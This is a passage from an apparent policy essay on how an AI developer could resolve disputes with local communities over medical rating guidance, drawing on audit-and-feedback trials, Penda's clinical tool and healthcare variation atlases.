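A mixed panel is the best choice for most serious disputes, but also the slowest. Who should sit on it depends on the question. Coyne argues that when people judge a fact such as harm, a wide range of experience matters more than matching the population's proportions, because sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. When a decision rests on the public's authority, members should be a random or representative sample. A panel on the risks of fever therefore needs doctors who know malaria and nurses from small clinics, while a panel on how East's families weigh a night at home against a journey should consist mostly of those families.

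Coyne also warns companies against crediting a decision to independent people while keeping control of it. A developer does this if it picks panel members because they agree with it, or overrules them whenever they disagree. A developer may have good reason to keep a veto over dangerous advice, but it should announce the veto in advance and take responsibility for using it.

The right of reply has a precedent in health policy. The King's Fund, a British think tank, proposed requiring local health organisations to explain publicly why their rates of care differ from others' (cited in Love and Ehrenberg, 2014, *Addressing unwarranted variation*, a review for New Zealand's health quality commission).

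A similar arrangement for South might begin with the developer sending the district the disputed cases, the current guidance and the reasons for suspecting an error. South would have 30 days to respond with local facts, evidence or an account of what families want. Panel members, half of them from South, would first write down their judgments separately, as the Kenyan physicians did, so that the most senior person could not decide the answer for the group. They would then publish their decision, naming any mistake they found. South could appeal once to a new panel, and new evidence would reopen the case at any time. Until the panel decided, the developer would use the expected-harm rule.

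This procedure needs actual cases, but some designs send only scores or averaged updates. With those designs, South would have to agree to release some cases with patients' details removed, or let the panel read them at the clinic.

### Calling an error culture, and a habit the standard

A community can defend a mistake by calling it part of its culture. Doctors' groups and hospitals have sometimes kept their practices for other reasons. In a survey of American hospitals that Love and Ehrenberg describe, one respondent who was not concerned about variation said it brought in a lot of extra revenue. Levesque and Sutherland would ask whether a treatment serves the patient's interests or the provider's.

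Patients' satisfaction is not a reliable defence either. At Penda, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who received an inappropriate one. Korom and colleagues suspect patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. In the randomized trial, AI Consult did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever. Agweyu and colleagues suggest the habit may be deeply ingrained, although the group was also small. Patients who haven't heard that an antibiotic won't help them have not made an informed choice, even though a clinic could describe prescribing it as respect for what they want.

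A community that claims a value should therefore be able to name it and show that the people affected still hold it once they know the facts. East could probably do this for mild fevers. South could do it only for families who would still choose home care after reading the current guidance.

The opposite danger is that a large or powerful group mistakes its own habits for the standard. For example, the Gemini models tend to apply American criteria to patients elsewhere, and the chatbot for Indian women lost marks over a list of American fish. Outsiders from the majority may not notice such errors because their own practice looks normal to them.

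A developer could hide from the panel which view belongs to the majority and ask both sides for the same evidence. The nine ordinary districts would then have to show that waiting overnight is safe for the children they see, just as South would have to support its own advice. If neither side could do so, the panel should call both positions unresolved. The developer should also publish how often panels rule against large and small communities. A lopsided record would be a reason to have a different panel re-examine a sample of the decisions, though it would not prove bias, because some communities may make more mistakes.

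### Telling a community that it is wrong

Withholding South's ratings protects the model but doesn't help the children whose parents ask a nurse instead, so the developer should report the error back to South. Medical researchers have tested how well this kind of reporting works under the name "audit and feedback", which means measuring what health professionals do, comparing it with a standard and showing them the result. Cochrane's 2026 review, *Audit and feedback*, combined 292 randomized trials, most of them involving doctors.

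Feedback raised the share of cases in which professionals followed the desired practice by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The median improvement was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. In the earlier example with invented percentages, South's raters followed the guidance in 55% of the cases where it required a clinic visit and chose home care in the other 45%. An average gain would bring them to about 61%, compared with 95% in the ordinary districts. South might improve more than average, because feedback tends to help more where performance starts low, but the developer shouldn't assume that one report will make South's ratings safe to use.

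Feedback had larger effects when professionals saw their own results instead of their team's, when they had a plan for improving, and when it came from a respected colleague they already knew. Comparing people with top performers or a fixed benchmark also helped, but the review found no significant benefit from comparing them with the average of their peers. Most of these findings come from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the overall effect. They suggest that each nurse in South should see her own answers next to the current guidance, and hear about them from a senior nurse she trusts.

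Penda's experience is similar. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then fixed some technical problems, arranged coaching by colleagues and told clinicians how they ranked among their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those without it. Towards the end of the study, however, the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts began to leave more of them unresolved again, and may have stopped paying attention. A district average could similarly improve while a few raters kept making most of the errors.

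East should not receive this kind of feedback about its preference for home care. A report that ranked districts by how closely they matched a benchmark would pressure East to give up a legitimate value, and East's raters might learn to hide that preference.

### Why publishing differences is seldom enough

A developer could instead publish a map of how the districts' judgments differ and hope that the districts correct themselves. Health researchers have tried this for decades. The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, which grew out of Wennberg's work, produced more than 40 reports over 25 years (Bronner and Goodman, 2022, *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*), and many countries have followed its example. Levesque and Sutherland consider such atlases important but find limited evidence that they reduce variation. Even readers who decide that a difference is unwarranted usually get little help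 working out who should act and how.

Love and Ehrenberg summarise a survey of English bodies that paid for local health care, which were among the national atlas's intended readers. Of the 53 chief executives who responded, 25 said they did not use the atlas. Some had not heard of it, some lacked staff to analyse it, and others thought it irrelevant to local decisions. Organisations that do respond to such figures often think at first that the data must be wrong.

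Atlases seem to work better as part of a larger effort. After Australia's first atlas showed large differences in hospital stays for stroke, an agency in New South Wales published death and readmission rates adjusted for patients' age and other illnesses. Clinicians helped explain the differences, and the state introduced programmes such as remote access to stroke specialists. Levesque and Sutherland report that deaths within 30 days of the most common type of stroke have since fallen by 3.6% and that hospitals have become more alike.

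The same atlas found a sevenfold difference between areas in rates of knee arthroscopy, a keyhole operation that does not help most people with osteoarthritis of the knee. *What next for the Australian Atlas of Healthcare Variation series* (Giles, Buchan and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. The commission behind the atlas issued a standard for treating the condition and briefed health officials in a state with high rates. In 2018 the government stopped paying for the operation to treat ordinary wear. Between 2013 and 2023, the national rate among people aged 55 and over fell from 495 to 209 per 100,000. Nobody can say how much of this fall the atlas caused, because evidence against the operation was also accumulating and new clinical recommendations appeared at about the same time.

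South's equivalent of the payment rule may be a leaflet or computer template that still contains the withdrawn guidance. If the clinic keeps using it, new nurses will learn the old advice, and the developer will have to keep correcting their ratings. The report to South should therefore go to whoever can replace the leaflet or template, as well as to the raters.
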